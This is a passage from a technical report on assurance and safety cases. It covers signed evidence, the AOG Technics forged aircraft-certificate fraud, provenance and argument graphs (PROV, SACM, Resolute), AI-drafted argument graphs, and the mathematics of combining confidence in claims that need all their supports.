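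The car's own report could also be false, because tampered software could report the expected hash without computing it. To prevent this, manufacturers can have a protected chip measure the software as it starts and sign the result with a key that the software cannot read. The match is also only as recent as the last report, and an over-the-air update can make it out of date. The carmaker would therefore have to check again after every update, and check every car if the claim is about every car.

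The carmaker could justify the 0.99, or a higher figure, with these precautions. Otherwise, the figure may be based on little more than trust in a version number that someone typed into a form.

### The forged certificates of AOG Technics

AOG Technics was a British broker of aircraft engine parts. Its director, Jose Zamora, ran it from his home office in Surrey, according to the Serious Fraud Office, the British agency that prosecuted him. Between January 2019 and July 2023, the company sold 60,234 parts with false release certificates for about £6.9 million, which was about 90% of its revenue. Many of the parts were for the CFM56, an engine that powers Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s.

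In *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks*, the judge, Picken (2026), explained how the certificates are supposed to work. Before a manufacturer ships a new part, an approved inspector checks it and signs a certificate whose main purpose is to declare the part airworthy. The certificate names the manufacturer and has a unique tracking number. The manufacturer must keep a copy so others can check the data later.

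Zamora first used copies of about 140 apparently genuine certificates, which an employee of the Portuguese airline TAP had emailed to him. He altered some details and sent the certificates out with parts of unknown origin. From April 2020 he made his own certificates, using editable templates from a graphic designer. He also forged shipping memos to make it look as if AOG had bought the parts directly from Safran, one of the engine's two manufacturers. A buyer who compared the memo with the certificate would have found that they agreed, because he had produced both.

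TAP started buying from AOG in April 2022, and the parts ended up in 52 engines. The forgery came to light in June 2023, while TAP and the manufacturer were already discussing the correct configuration of a damper. TAP mentioned that it had also received dampers of this kind from AOG and passed on the details of the certificate. The manufacturer replied that the supposed signatory was not an employee. TAP could have asked the same question about any of the certificates during the previous 14 months. In August 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended this check to everyone who had obtained parts from AOG.

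Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. On 23 February 2026 Picken sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison and banned him from being a company director for eight years. The Serious Fraud Office's *AOG Technics Ltd* (2024), a case page updated on the day of the sentence, says proceedings to recover the money are continuing. The Serious Fraud Office's *Proceeds of Crime*, which covers its recovery actions up to August 2026, lists no order against him.

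In its press release, the agency called the case a £39.3 million fraud. That figure is an estimate of the victims' losses. Much of it is the cost to American Airlines of removing engines, leasing replacements and making repairs. Picken noted that the estimate left out some customers, but also accepted that some losses might overlap.

Digital signatures would have made most of Zamora's methods much harder. Changing any field of a signed certificate invalidates the signature, and he could not have signed a new one in Safran's name without Safran's private key. But a signature does not link the certificate to a particular box of bolts. AOG sometimes used one false certificate for several sales. A dishonest broker could do the same with a genuine signed certificate, and every copy would pass the check. Software does not have this problem, because anyone can compute a file's hash and compare it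 with the signed one. A buyer of bolts needs a serial number on each part, or a manufacturer that can say how many parts each certificate covered and who bought them. Certificates for new parts include a serial number only where regulations require one.

A forged certificate also leaves the condition of the part unknown. Zamora told the court that he had believed all the parts were airworthy and knew of no safety problem with any of them. Picken answered that, without genuine documents, nobody could know whether the parts met the requirements. The airlines did not know either, and grounded aircraft to replace the parts. In a safety case, a claim supported by forged evidence is likewise unproven but not necessarily false, and that is usually reason enough not to rely on it.

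### A genuine signature on a false statement

All the AOG certificates were inauthentic, so the case does not show what happens when a certificate is authentic but wrong. That would happen if an approved inspector signed for a part without looking at it, or looked and missed a crack. If a buyer then called the manufacturer to check the certificate, the manufacturer would confirm that the signature was real.

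A mistake in the carmaker's scoring script could produce the same result without any dishonesty. If the script records a pass for an empty log and the laboratory signs the report in good faith, the signature is valid, the hash matches the installed file, and the verifier accepts both. Someone has to open the logs or run the script on an empty one to find the mistake.

Non-repudiation helps a little with accuracy. An engineer who knows she cannot later deny signing a report has a reason to read it before she signs. The effect depends on whether anyone ever checks, and it does not help with mistakes the signer could not have noticed.

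Even a true and complete record may have no bearing on the claim that matters most. Suppose the build server produces a valid attestation for 99% of builds, whether or not the detector in them can recognise pedestrians well enough. A valid attestation then scores zero on the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure as evidence that the detector is good enough. If the three hashes match 99% of the time when the tested build is the one installed, and 0.1% of the time when it is not, a match scores about 0.998 (0.989 / 0.991) as evidence that the tested build is installed.

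## How claims and evidence are linked in a graph

A signed record covers one step in the history of one item, such as a build or test run. A safety case can depend on hundreds of these records. If engineers store the records and claims together as an evidence graph, a program can follow the links between them to identify, for example, which claims to recheck after a software update.

The graph needs links that show where an item came from and links that show what someone thinks it supports. Each kind of link has a published standard.

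### Where an item came from

W3C, the main standards body for the web, publishes PROV, a family of standards for recording provenance. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines three types of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a printed report or a car. An activity, such as a test run, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a running program.

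The phrase "fixed aspects" means that something that changes can become a new entity. In Moreau and Missier's example, a car driven from Boston to Cambridge may be two entities, "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge". Likewise, retraining the carmaker's detector creates a second entity, which is a revision of the first. An engineer who overwrites the old node loses the record of which version the old tests covered.

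The links have past-tense names because they describe what has already happened. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and an activity *was associated with* an agent. One entity *was derived from* another if the earlier one affected it. Moreau and Missier warn that use does not prove derivation. A painter may mix a colour while painting and never put it on the canvas. The activity used the paint, but most people would not say that the picture was derived from it.

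### What an item supports

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a standard from the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, for storing assurance cases in a form that software can read. OMG's web page for the standard, *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), lists version 2.3 (October 2023) as the formal version and version 2.4 (September 2026) as a beta.

In version 2.3 of OMG's Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), an "AssertedInference" link runs from one claim to a second claim that the first is meant to establish. An "AssertedEvidence" link runs from a reference to an artifact, such as a test report, to a claim that the artifact helps to establish. An "AssertedContext" link gives the conditions under which a claim is meant to hold. OMG notes that whoever links a report to a claim is asserting that the report supports the claim.

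A graph has to distinguish support from derivation, as a failed test shows. If the detector misses its target, the test report has the same provenance links as a report of a successful test, to the same recordings, script and detector, yet it is evidence against the claim. SACM lets the author mark a link as counter-evidence, but provenance links cannot be used to record this difference. The test report also depends on the scoring script, so a program that treated all links alike would wrongly count the script as evidence that the car detects pedestrians.

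SACM also has a link to show that one artifact supports another. OMG warns that this link can be ambiguous and recommends writing out the claims involved instead. OMG makes SACM's argument model and artifact model separate compliance points, so a tool can conform to one without the other. A company that wants both kinds of link should check which points a tool covers.

### The braking example as a graph

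The table below shows the carmaker's case as a small graph. Support links run from the second column to the first. Provenance links run from the second column to the third, each passing through an activity such as a test run. The fifth claim is the extra premise that Bloomfield and Rushby would add, which the example has so far assumed.

| Claim | Evidence | What the activity behind the evidence used |
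|---|---|---|
| Data: the test data represent the road | Sampling report | Road recordings, traffic statistics |
| Performance: the detector met its target on those data | Test report | Road recordings, labels, detector 7, scoring script |
| Build: the tested build is the one installed | Hash comparison | Detector 7, the car's report of its installed software |
| Monitor: a monitor catches unfamiliar scenes | Monitor report | Staged scenes, monitor 3, detector 7, scoring script |
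| Completeness: nothing else could make the top claim false | None | None |

All five claims support the top claim, that the braking function detects pedestrians well enough for use on public roads. Some provenance links go further back. A contractor made the labels from the road recordings. Engineers trained detector 7 on a separate set of recordings. They built monitor 3 from detector 7 because the monitor compares the detector's internal values with those typical in training.

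### Tracing a claim to its raw sources

1. Start from the claim and follow the support links down, through any lower claims, to the evidence.
2. From each item of evidence, go to the activity that generated it, then to everything that activity used and everyone responsible for it.
3. Repeat step 2 for each item found, until there are no earlier inputs.
4. List the items where the paths end.

The paths for the performance claim end at the road recordings, the training recordings and the scoring script. The graph includes the filming of both sets of recordings, with dates and places, so they are raw sources. It includes no activity that generated the scoring script, but somebody must have written it, so this path ends at a gap in the records. A program can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the graph includes an activity that generated the last item.

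### Finding claims with no evidence

1. List every claim that has no support link from an item of evidence or from a lower claim.
2. Separate the claims whose author has declared that they need no support.
3. From each claim on either list, follow the support links up to every claim that depends on it.

In the braking example, the program lists the completeness claim and then the top claim, which depends on it. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM) labels such a claim "needsSupport" if its author knows it requires more evidence or argument, and "axiomatic" if the author declares it true. A hurried engineer could clear the first list by labelling everything "axiomatic", so step 2 should produce a second list for a reviewer to approve.

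### Finding a common source

1. For each item of evidence, collect everything on its provenance paths, including people and tools.
2. Compare these collections for every pair of items and list what each pair shares.
3. Have someone decide which of the shared items could make both pieces of evidence wrong together.

Four items of evidence make six pairs. In one pair, the test report and the monitor report are both about detector 7 and use the same scoring script. The carmaker wants both reports to cover the same detector, but the shared script is a weakness because a single mistake in it could make both reports too favourable. How much that should reduce confidence depends on the rule used to combine the evidence.

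Several items of evidence can depend on the same source, such as a person or an instrument. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) started from a real problem. After a company issued a safety case, someone discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that used it, but the safety case was a tree, with no links between tests in different branches.

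They tried a remedy on a safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. They added details to each item, such as who wrote it, who approved it and when, and what equipment was used. A program then searched for suspicious patterns. It flagged a 29-page verification report that an approver had signed less than three hours after receiving it. The program looked up her other approvals, which covered almost all the verification reports, and calculated that doubting them would reduce confidence in the top claim by 67.68%.

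The pattern is more informative than the percentage. Hobbs and colleagues criticise the false precision that comes from combining rough estimates, and they treat the confidence values in a safety case only as starting points. The warning also depends on an assumption about how fast a person can review a report. Three hours for 29 pages is about six minutes a page, which a careful reviewer might manage. The researchers added the names and times to the example by hand, so the result demonstrates the method but doesn't reveal anything about a real project. It shows that a program can find an approver with a heavy workload before anything goes wrong, so that the company can ask a second person to check her work.

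### Finding the claims that a change reopens

1. Add the new version as a new entity with its own hash, and link it to the old version as a revision.
2. From the old version, follow the provenance links forwards to every activity that used it and everything those activities generated. Repeat until nothing new appears.
3. Mark every item of evidence found in this way as needing review.
4. From those items, follow the support links up to the top claim, and mark each claim on the way. Also mark any claim with a context link to the old version, and the claims above it.
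5. Have someone decide, for each marked item, whether to repeat the work, justify keeping the old result or withdraw the claim.

Step 2 follows every use of the old version, including uses that may have had no effect, like the painter's unused colour, so it produces some false alarms. A query restricted to *was derived from* links would produce fewer but would miss any tool or file whose influence nobody had recorded.

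A program can start the procedure automatically when the hash of a file in use no longer matches the hash in the evidence. This check can't detect changes that leave every file untouched. For example, electric scooters may become so common that the carmaker's recordings no longer represent the traffic. The carmaker can therefore also give evidence an expiry date, and a program can start the procedure at step 3 when that date passes.

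| What happens | How the carmaker learns of it | Evidence to review | Claims to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the detector | The hash changes | Test report, hash comparison, monitor report | Performance, build, monitor, top claim |
| Engineers correct the scoring script | The hash changes | Test report, monitor report | Performance, monitor, top claim |
| The sampling report expires | The date passes | Sampling report | Data, top claim |
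| A camera used for the road recordings was out of focus | Someone reports it | Sampling report, test report | Data, performance, top claim |

Retraining detector 7 produces detector 8. The old test report is still valid for cars that run detector 7, but it doesn't cover detector 8. The monitor report needs review even if the monitor hasn't changed, because monitor 3 relies on the typical internal values of detector 7. If the graph lacked that link, the carmaker might retest the detector but keep using an outdated trial to support the monitor claim.

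The data claim stays closed because the road recordings still represent the road equally well. But if engineers included some of those recordings in the new training data, repeating the old test would partly measure how well detector 8 has memorized them. The carmaker can check for this by comparing the inputs used to build detector 8 with those used in the repeated test, as in the search for common sources.

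Hash changes and expiry dates are both crude triggers for rechecking evidence. Recompiling a program can change its hash without changing its behaviour, and an expiry date is a guess about how long the evidence will remain valid.

### How often evidence goes out of date

*AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) proposes expiry dates for the evidence behind software design decisions. When a date passes, the team must validate the evidence again, waive the expiry with written reasons, or retire the decision. In one example, a team chose version 6.2 of the database Redis based on a benchmark valid until 15 January 2026. A week after that date, the team waived the expiry until 1 March because it planned to upgrade Redis in February and rerun the benchmark afterwards.

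In another example, a team's evidence for a decision was documentation for the 2023 version of a payment service. The team read the documentation for the 2024 version and found that it still supported the decision. Out-of-date evidence is a reason to check a claim, which may well still be true. Gilda and Gilda also propose a scoring formula that drops expired evidence to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

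To see how common the problem is, they audited 62 design decisions in two internal software projects, using records from December 2025 and January 2026. They classed the evidence for 14 decisions as stale: 7 of 32 in a web application with one developer, and 7 of 30 in a set of small linked services with two developers. They summarise this as 20–25% of decisions within two months. Developers had already found 12 of the 14 during incidents or while restructuring code, and the other two were found only in the audit.

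The percentage depends heavily on the expiry dates, which the projects had not used. Gilda and Gilda assigned them afterwards, allowing 60 days for the web application and 45 for the services. Shorter periods would have produced more stale evidence without any change in the software. Gilda and Gilda had no independent record of when a decision had become wrong, and they acknowledge a risk of bias because they applied their own framework to their own projects. The audit gives some reason to think that small software teams let evidence lapse unnoticed. It can't support an estimate for safety cases, where teams are larger and usually have formal rules for changes.

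### Tools that build and check the graph

Some tools keep an argument up to date by generating it from the design. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) presents one for systems modelled in AADL, a language for describing hardware and software architecture. The user writes general rules for what justifies a claim, and the tool applies them to every relevant part of the model. If a rule calls for an outside analysis, the tool runs it each time, so the result cannot be older than the model.

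Gacek and colleagues applied the tool to a small drone. One claim was that the motor controller received messages only from the ground station, which required every message to pass through a decryption component. The claim passed on one version of the model but failed on another, which included a safety controller that could send messages without going through decryption. The rules were the same both times, so nobody had to remember that the new controller affected a security claim.

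The approach works well for properties that a computer can derive from a design. It helps less with road recordings or staged scenes, which a tool can't regenerate automatically. The result also depends on the model matching the real drone. If a technician connects a component missing from the model, the claim still passes.

Other tools mainly store evidence or check its form. The University of York's *Isabelle/SACM* builds SACM into Isabelle, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, so authors can link a claim to a formal verification result. *RACK* (Moitra, Cuddihy and colleagues, 2023) is a database for assurance evidence that stores facts as triples, each made of two items and the relation between them.

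*Weaving the Web of Assurance* (Karpati, Gao and Carte, 2026), a more ambitious proposal from the nuclear industry, puts the whole case into a property graph, in which both nodes and links can have attributes. The graph has nine types of node, including contributors to risk, properties the system must have, parts of the design, verification activities and evidence. Each item of evidence has a date, a provenance field and a period of validity. Reviewers can query the graph for risks that no property addresses, obligations with no evidence, expired tests, and everything downstream of a change.

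Their graph can also apply one rule in many places and detect conflicts. In their example, a security rule allows data to flow only out of a reactor's protection system. A later rule would have an AI diagnostics tool send acknowledgements back along the same path. The program rejects that part of the later rule and keeps the rest.

Karpati and colleagues describe the work as conceptual and experimental. They plan to use a language model to load public licensing applications into such a graph, then test whether reviewers find problems faster or more reliably than by reading the documents alone. This trial would be more informative than the examples so far, which show that the queries are possible but not that they improve reviews. The language model could misread the documents, which may make the results hard to interpret, so Karpati and colleagues plan spot checks.

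### Graphs that AI drafts or checks

Language models can write the claims and links as well as load them. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes a design in which a model drafts part of an argument from retrieved documents and a conventional program decides whether to accept it. The program applies five rules:

- Every claim has at least one link to evidence, or a label that marks it as an assumption for a person to approve.
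- All evidence comes from an authorised source.
- The argument includes every required step.
- No two claims contradict each other, unless the graph represents the conflict openly.
- Every AI-written node has a PROV record of the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any human edits.

If a draft breaks a rule, the program reports why, and the model or a person repairs the draft. If a model version later turned out to be unreliable, an auditor could use the PROV record to find every argument that version had drafted.

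Moghaddam argues that these rules keep unsupported claims out of the record. They do exclude claims with no link to evidence, but a model could link a claim to a genuine but irrelevant passage from an authorised document, and the draft would still satisfy the first two rules. Moghaddam acknowledges that linking a claim to a source does not guarantee that the claim is correct. A person therefore still needs to read the passage and judge whether it supports the claim. Moghaddam illustrates the design with worked examples and does not measure how many bad links would get through.

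A second use of AI is to look for links that seem wrong or missing. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, trained graph neural networks, which represent each node by numbers computed from its text and its neighbours. They collected 46 assurance cases written by people and 217 drafted by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One task was to predict which pairs of nodes were linked. On the human-written cases, the network's ROC-AUC was about 0.76, meaning it ranked a linked pair above an unlinked one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

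At that level, a reviewer could use the network's suggestions to decide where to look, but would have to check them. The network also learns which links authors usually make, so it can learn mistakes that authors repeat. The explanation methods that Ikhwantri and Marijan tried were only moderately faithful to how the network reached its predictions, so a reviewer could not rely on them to learn why it had suggested a link.

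In the other task, the network had to tell whether a person or GPT-4o had written a case. Its F1 score was about 0.94, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that belong to the target class with the share of that class that was flagged. A high score is easier to reach here because AI drafts make up most of the collection. If AI-written is the target class, a program that labeled all 263 cases AI-written would score 0.90.

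The data also contain clues that have little to do with authorship. Of the human-written cases, 39 are safety trees for drones, and only seven use GSN, the notation used in the AI drafts. The AI drafts came without links, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add them, and the network may have learned to recognise how GPT-4o adds links. Ikhwantri and Marijan offer the method as a way to flag cases for closer inspection and do not claim that it measures a case's quality.

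Their comparison of the AI drafts with the human originals is more useful for deciding what to inspect. They matched the nodes of each draft to those of the original and checked whether the links agreed. On the same 0-to-1 scale, agreement on links was about 0.18 for one group of cases and 0.50 for the other. A different link is not necessarily a mistake, because people can reasonably structure an argument in different ways. Still, a reviewer of an AI-drafted case should probably spend at least as much time on the links as on the wording of the claims.

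### Upkeep, wrong links and graphs that look complete

Upkeep is the most obvious drawback. Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, observes that a seemingly minor change can have a major effect on a safety case, and that working out this effect can be slow and expensive. He also found that safety standards lacked guidelines for maintaining safety cases. A graph speeds up the search for affected claims, but only if someone has entered the links. Hobbs and colleagues found it tedious to annotate their 42 items of evidence by hand, especially with dates and times. They expect companies to take such details from their existing document management systems. Build servers and test programs can also record hashes and inputs automatically. Support links are harder to automate because each one is a judgement.

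The level of detail also affects how much work engineers have to do. Suppose the carmaker replaces one faulty recording out of 10,000. If the graph treats the recordings as a single entity with one hash, the query marks the whole test report for review. If each recording is a separate entity, engineers can see that they need to rerun only one drive, but they have thousands more nodes to manage. PROV leaves this choice to its users. Because a program can compute the hashes, the carmaker might reasonably keep one for each recording but link claims only to the whole report.

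Missing links are harder to notice than unnecessary ones. An unnecessary link causes a false alarm, which an engineer can investigate and dismiss, although engineers may start dismissing alarms without looking if too many are false. If nobody recorded that monitor 3 depends on detector 7, a query for everything that depends on detector 7 would omit monitor 3, and nothing in the graph would show the omission. One way to check for missing links is to pick a past change whose effects are known, run the query on the graph as it stood before the change, and see whether the results include those effects.

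A complete set of links can also give false reassurance. A query for hazards without an assessment would have missed the Nimrod's hazard H73 once it had been given an unfounded "Tolerable" rating. Karpati and colleagues similarly warn that a reader who looks only at a diagram generated from their graph by a program may miss connections the graph contains, or assume that the tidy tree shows all the reasoning.

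## Combining confidence when a claim needs all its support

The carmaker's engineers gave the four supports of the braking claim confidences of 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.70. Even if each number is right, they only give a range for the probability that all four supports are true. The exact probability also depends on whether the supports tend to fail together, which the numbers do not show.

### The highest and lowest possible values

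All four supports can be true only if the monitor support is true, and its probability is 0.70. The probability that all four are true is therefore at most 0.70, the smallest of the four values.

The lower limit comes from the doubts. The doubt in a support is one minus its confidence, so the four doubts are 0.10, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.30. The probability that at least one support is false cannot exceed their sum, 0.46, because the sum counts every possible failure at least once. The probability that all four are true is therefore at least 1 − 0.46 = 0.54. If the doubts add up to more than one, the lower limit is zero. For n supports with confidences c₁ to cₙ:

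max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − cᵢ)) ≤ P(all supports true) ≤ min(cᵢ)

Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) prove both in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, a paper on judging whether AI agents have completed their tasks.

The true value can lie at either end of the range. It is 0.54 if no two supports can be false at once, and 0.70 if the monitor support is false whenever any other support is false. If the supports are independent, meaning that learning about some of them does not change the probability of the rest, the true value is the product of their probabilities, about 0.59.

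| Rule | Calculation | Result | As the probability that all four supports are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.30) | 0.54 | The lowest possible value |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.70 | 0.59 | Exact if the supports are independent |
| Weakest link | The smallest of the four | 0.70 | The highest possible value |
| Mean | (0.90 + 0.95 + 0.99 + 0.70) / 4 | 0.885 | Impossible |

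If the confidences differ, their mean is larger than the smallest of them. The smallest is the upper limit on the probability that all the supports are true, so the mean cannot be that probability. If the confidences are all equal, the mean equals the upper limit, which is a possible value but the most favourable one.

A common source can make the true value differ from the product. In the carmaker's evidence graph, the detector's test report and the monitor report used the same scoring script. Suppose the only reason to doubt the detector's result is that the script may be faulty, and that if it is, both supports are false. The 0.30 doubt about the monitor then already includes the 0.05 doubt about the detector. Both supports are true with probability 0.70, compared with 0.665 if they were independent. If the other two supports are independent, all four are true with probability 0.62.

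When the two reports share a script, the result is higher than the product because the product counts the doubt about the script twice. The higher figure is justified only if the engineers included that doubt in both confidences. If they rated each report as though the script were certainly sound, both confidences are too high, and so is the result of every rule.

### The case for adding up doubts

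Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both the product and the sum of doubts for their Assurance 2.0 method. They preferred the sum of doubts where subclaims might be correlated, because it requires no assumption about how they are related. If the individual confidences are right, the true probability cannot be lower than the sum-of-doubts result. The product can be too high, since the true probability could be as low as 0.54. A carmaker that cannot show independence can therefore defend 0.54 but not 0.59.

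Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both rules give lower confidence towards the top of a large argument. With 100 supports at 0.99 each, the product is 0.37 and the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero. The sum-of-doubts rule also gave zero for a claim in the cyber-misuse case of *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). The shape of the argument makes little difference under either rule, since regrouping the same supports under different subclaims usually leaves the total doubt unchanged.

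A low figure for a large case can be correct. If a claim needs 100 independent supports and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true is 37%. The objection is stronger if many of the doubts overlap, or if several supports address the same concern and the claim does not need all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend both rules as supplementary checks, because a low result can reveal a weak subclaim or a very large number of subclaims.

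They also keep the product for subclaims that build on one another. Suppose three subclaims have confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, which multiply to 0.61. If the second has a confidence of 0.89 once the first is true, and the third has 0.95 once both are true, the right calculation is 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.76. This is exact whether or not the subclaims are independent, but the engineers must estimate each confidence assuming the earlier subclaims are true.

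### When an average is correct

An average is correct when the subclaims cover separate situations and exactly one will apply. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, hazard 1 alone accounts for 60% of the risk, hazard 2 alone for 30%, and everything else for 10%. The confidences for the three situations are 90%, 95% and 80%, and weighting each by its share of the risk gives 90.5%. The plain mean is the special case in which all the shares are equal. The braking claim does not divide this way, because all four supports matter on every drive.

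Confidence in the top claim also depends on how it is worded. In the hazard example, 90.5% is the confidence that the system copes with whichever situation arises. If the top claim is that the system copes with all three, all three subclaims have to be true and the confidence cannot exceed 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the weighted average for arguments divided by hazard, component or operating condition, but many such claims are about all the hazards or all the components.

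One of Bloomfield and Rushby's own examples seems to misuse the average. They support a claim that software is correct with three subclaims, that it passed its tests (97%), that its specification is correct (99%) and that the test oracle is correct (92%), and average these to get 96%. But the argument needs all three to be true, and the probability of that is between 88% and 92%. They acknowledge that the subclaims depend on one another, and then analyse the example with a Bayesian network, a model in which the engineer specifies each dependence.

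Bloomfield and Rushby also reply to a critique by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods of putting numbers on assurance arguments. One of their counterexamples has 19 strong subclaims and one very weak one. If confidence is 0.99 in each strong subclaim and 0.10 in the weak one, the mean is 0.95. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged every subclaim to be true, so the weak one would already have stopped the assessment. This answer is convincing for a subclaim at 0.10 but less so for one at 0.70, which reviewers might well accept.

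In another counterexample, two subclaims have confidences of 95% and 50%, with a mean of 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten smaller subclaims, each still at 95%, the mean rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived because each smaller subclaim would deserve less confidence than the original. Their objection is fair if someone splits one test campaign into ten, but an author can also raise the mean by adding supports that are true but trivial. Adding four supports held with certainty would raise the mean for the braking claim from 0.885 to 0.94, while the results of the other three rules would not change.

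### How strict the weakest-link rule is

The weakest-link rule gives the highest probability consistent with the confidence in each support, although people often describe it as cautious, and it is cautious compared with the mean. The gap between this rule and the product or sum-of-doubts rule grows with the number of supports. For ten supports at 0.95, the weakest-link rule gives 0.95, the product about 0.60 and the sum-of-doubts rule 0.50. The weakest-link rule would still give 0.95 for a thousand such supports. *NeSyCat* (2026), a paper on combining logic with neural networks, describes the same property of the minimum and recommends the product when all the items must hold and the measurements are independent.

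The weakest-link rule is easier to justify when engineers use ordered grades such as low, medium and high. Grades have an order but no fixed distances between them, so adding or multiplying them makes no sense. Suppose one case has two medium supports and another has one low and one high. If the engineers code the grades as 1, 2 and 3, the means are equal. If they code them as 1, 2 and 10, the second case has the higher mean, and if they code them as 1, 5 and 6, the first does. The weakest-link rule gives medium for the first case and low for the second under any coding that keeps the order. However, it gives a case with one low support the same grade as a case with ten low supports.

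The weakest-link rule also shows which support to improve. In the braking example, raising the monitor's confidence to 0.90 would raise the result from 0.70 to 0.90. Gilda and Gilda argue that no other rule shows this as clearly, but the other cautious rules also point to the monitor. It contributes the largest doubt to the sum, and a given increase in confidence raises the product most when it goes to the smallest factor. The weakest-link rule is simpler to explain, but its result doesn't change when only other support improves. If better road recordings raised the data support from 0.90 to 0.99, the product would rise from 0.59 to 0.65, but the weakest-link result would stay at 0.70.

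### A claim can be true when a support is false

A claim may be true even when a support that its argument needs is false. For example, the carmaker's monitor might miss most unfamiliar scenes while the detector happens to recognise the pedestrians in them. Suppose the supports are independent, with a 0.59 probability that all are true, and that together they guarantee the braking claim. If the claim has a 50% chance of being true when at least one support is false, its probability is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 0.80.

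That is higher than the weakest support. The weakest-link rule therefore limits the confidence that this argument can justify, not how likely the claim is to be true. To use the 0.80 figure, a carmaker needs evidence for the 50%, which would amount to a further argument that the function is good enough without the monitor. The sum-of-doubts result of 0.54 remains a valid lower limit on the claim's probability, provided that the supports guarantee the claim when all of them are true.

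Some methods allow both for false supports and for true supports that fail to establish the claim. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes one by Hobbs and Lloyd, in which the engineer enters two kinds of setting for a claim that needs all its supports. A "link weight" is how far belief in the claim falls if one support alone is false. "Leakage" is the probability that the claim is false even though every support is true. It allows for doubt about the extra premise that nothing else could make the top claim false. If the carmaker set the leakage at 5% and treated the claim as false whenever a support is false, the product for the braking claim would fall from 0.59 to 0.56.

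### Two formal arguments for the minimum

The first formal argument comes from possibilistic logic, a theory of uncertainty that replaces probabilities with degrees of possibility and certainty. A statement is certain to the extent that its opposite is not possible. If failure of the monitor support has a possibility of 0.30, the support has a certainty of 0.70. Unlike in probability, the possibility of at least one failure is the largest of the separate possibilities, so it does not accumulate as supports are added. In the braking example it is 0.30, so the certainty that all four supports are true is exactly 0.70.

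Gilda and Gilda cite a survey of four decades of this work by Dubois and Prade, who call the principle "weakest link resolution". Argumentation theory has a related property, which *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) calls "weakest link limiting". The paper describes the minimum and the product as more cautious than the sum and the maximum.

Possibilistic logic shows that the weakest-link rule is consistent, but not that the carmaker's numbers are degrees of certainty as the theory defines them. In that theory, ten small doubts are no worse than one. This may suit rough grades of expert opinion, but it does not suit ten separate components that might each break, because the chance that at least one breaks increases with their number.

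The other argument concerns t-norms, which logicians use to combine degrees of truth with "and". A t-norm T combines two numbers between 0 and 1 and satisfies four conditions:

- The order of the numbers does not matter.
- With three or more numbers, it does not matter which pair comes first.
- Raising one of the numbers never lowers the result.
- Combining x with 1 gives x, so a certain support changes nothing.

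The minimum, the product and the sum-of-doubts rule all meet these conditions. A t-norm is idempotent if combining a value with itself gives the same value, T(x, x) = x. The minimum is the only idempotent t-norm. To prove this, suppose x is no larger than y. Then T(x, x) ≤ T(x, y) ≤ T(x, 1), because raising the second number cannot lower the result. The first term equals x by idempotence and the last equals x by the fourth condition, so T(x, y) also equals x, the smaller of the two.

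The minimum is not the only rule under which repeated evidence changes nothing, although Gilda and Gilda conclude that it is. The mean also has this property, called idempotence, since the mean of 0.7 and 0.7 is 0.7. A better argument against the mean is that it fails other conditions for a t-norm. Combining 0.7 with a support that is certain gives 0.85 rather than 0.7, and with three numbers the result depends on which two the engineer averages first.

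Idempotence is also not always desirable. If an author lists the same test report twice, the second entry should not change the result, but multiplying wrongly lowers it from 0.7 to 0.49. However, two different supports may each have a confidence of 0.7 for unrelated reasons, and then the second should lower the result. A rule that uses only the numbers cannot distinguish these cases. An evidence graph can help, because a program can use it to check whether two supports lead back to the same report.

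The same four conditions make the minimum the most lenient t-norm. T(x, y) cannot exceed T(x, 1), which is x, and likewise cannot exceed y, so no t-norm gives a higher result.

### A scale from the lowest value to the highest

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, treat the minimum as one end of a scale. The scale uses the ordered weighted average, which the engineer calculates by sorting the values from highest to lowest and then giving a weight to each position. For sorted values s₁ to sₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to one:

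OWA = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The braking values, from highest to lowest, are 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. Putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum, 0.70, and putting it all on the first gives the maximum, 0.99. Equal weights give the mean, 0.885. An engineer who wants a result between the minimum and the mean could put half the weight on each of the two lowest values, which gives 0.80.

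Gilda and Gilda summarise the weights in a pessimism parameter, which is 1 for the minimum, 0.5 for the mean and 0 for the maximum:

ρ = 1 − Σ(n − i)wᵢ / (n − 1)

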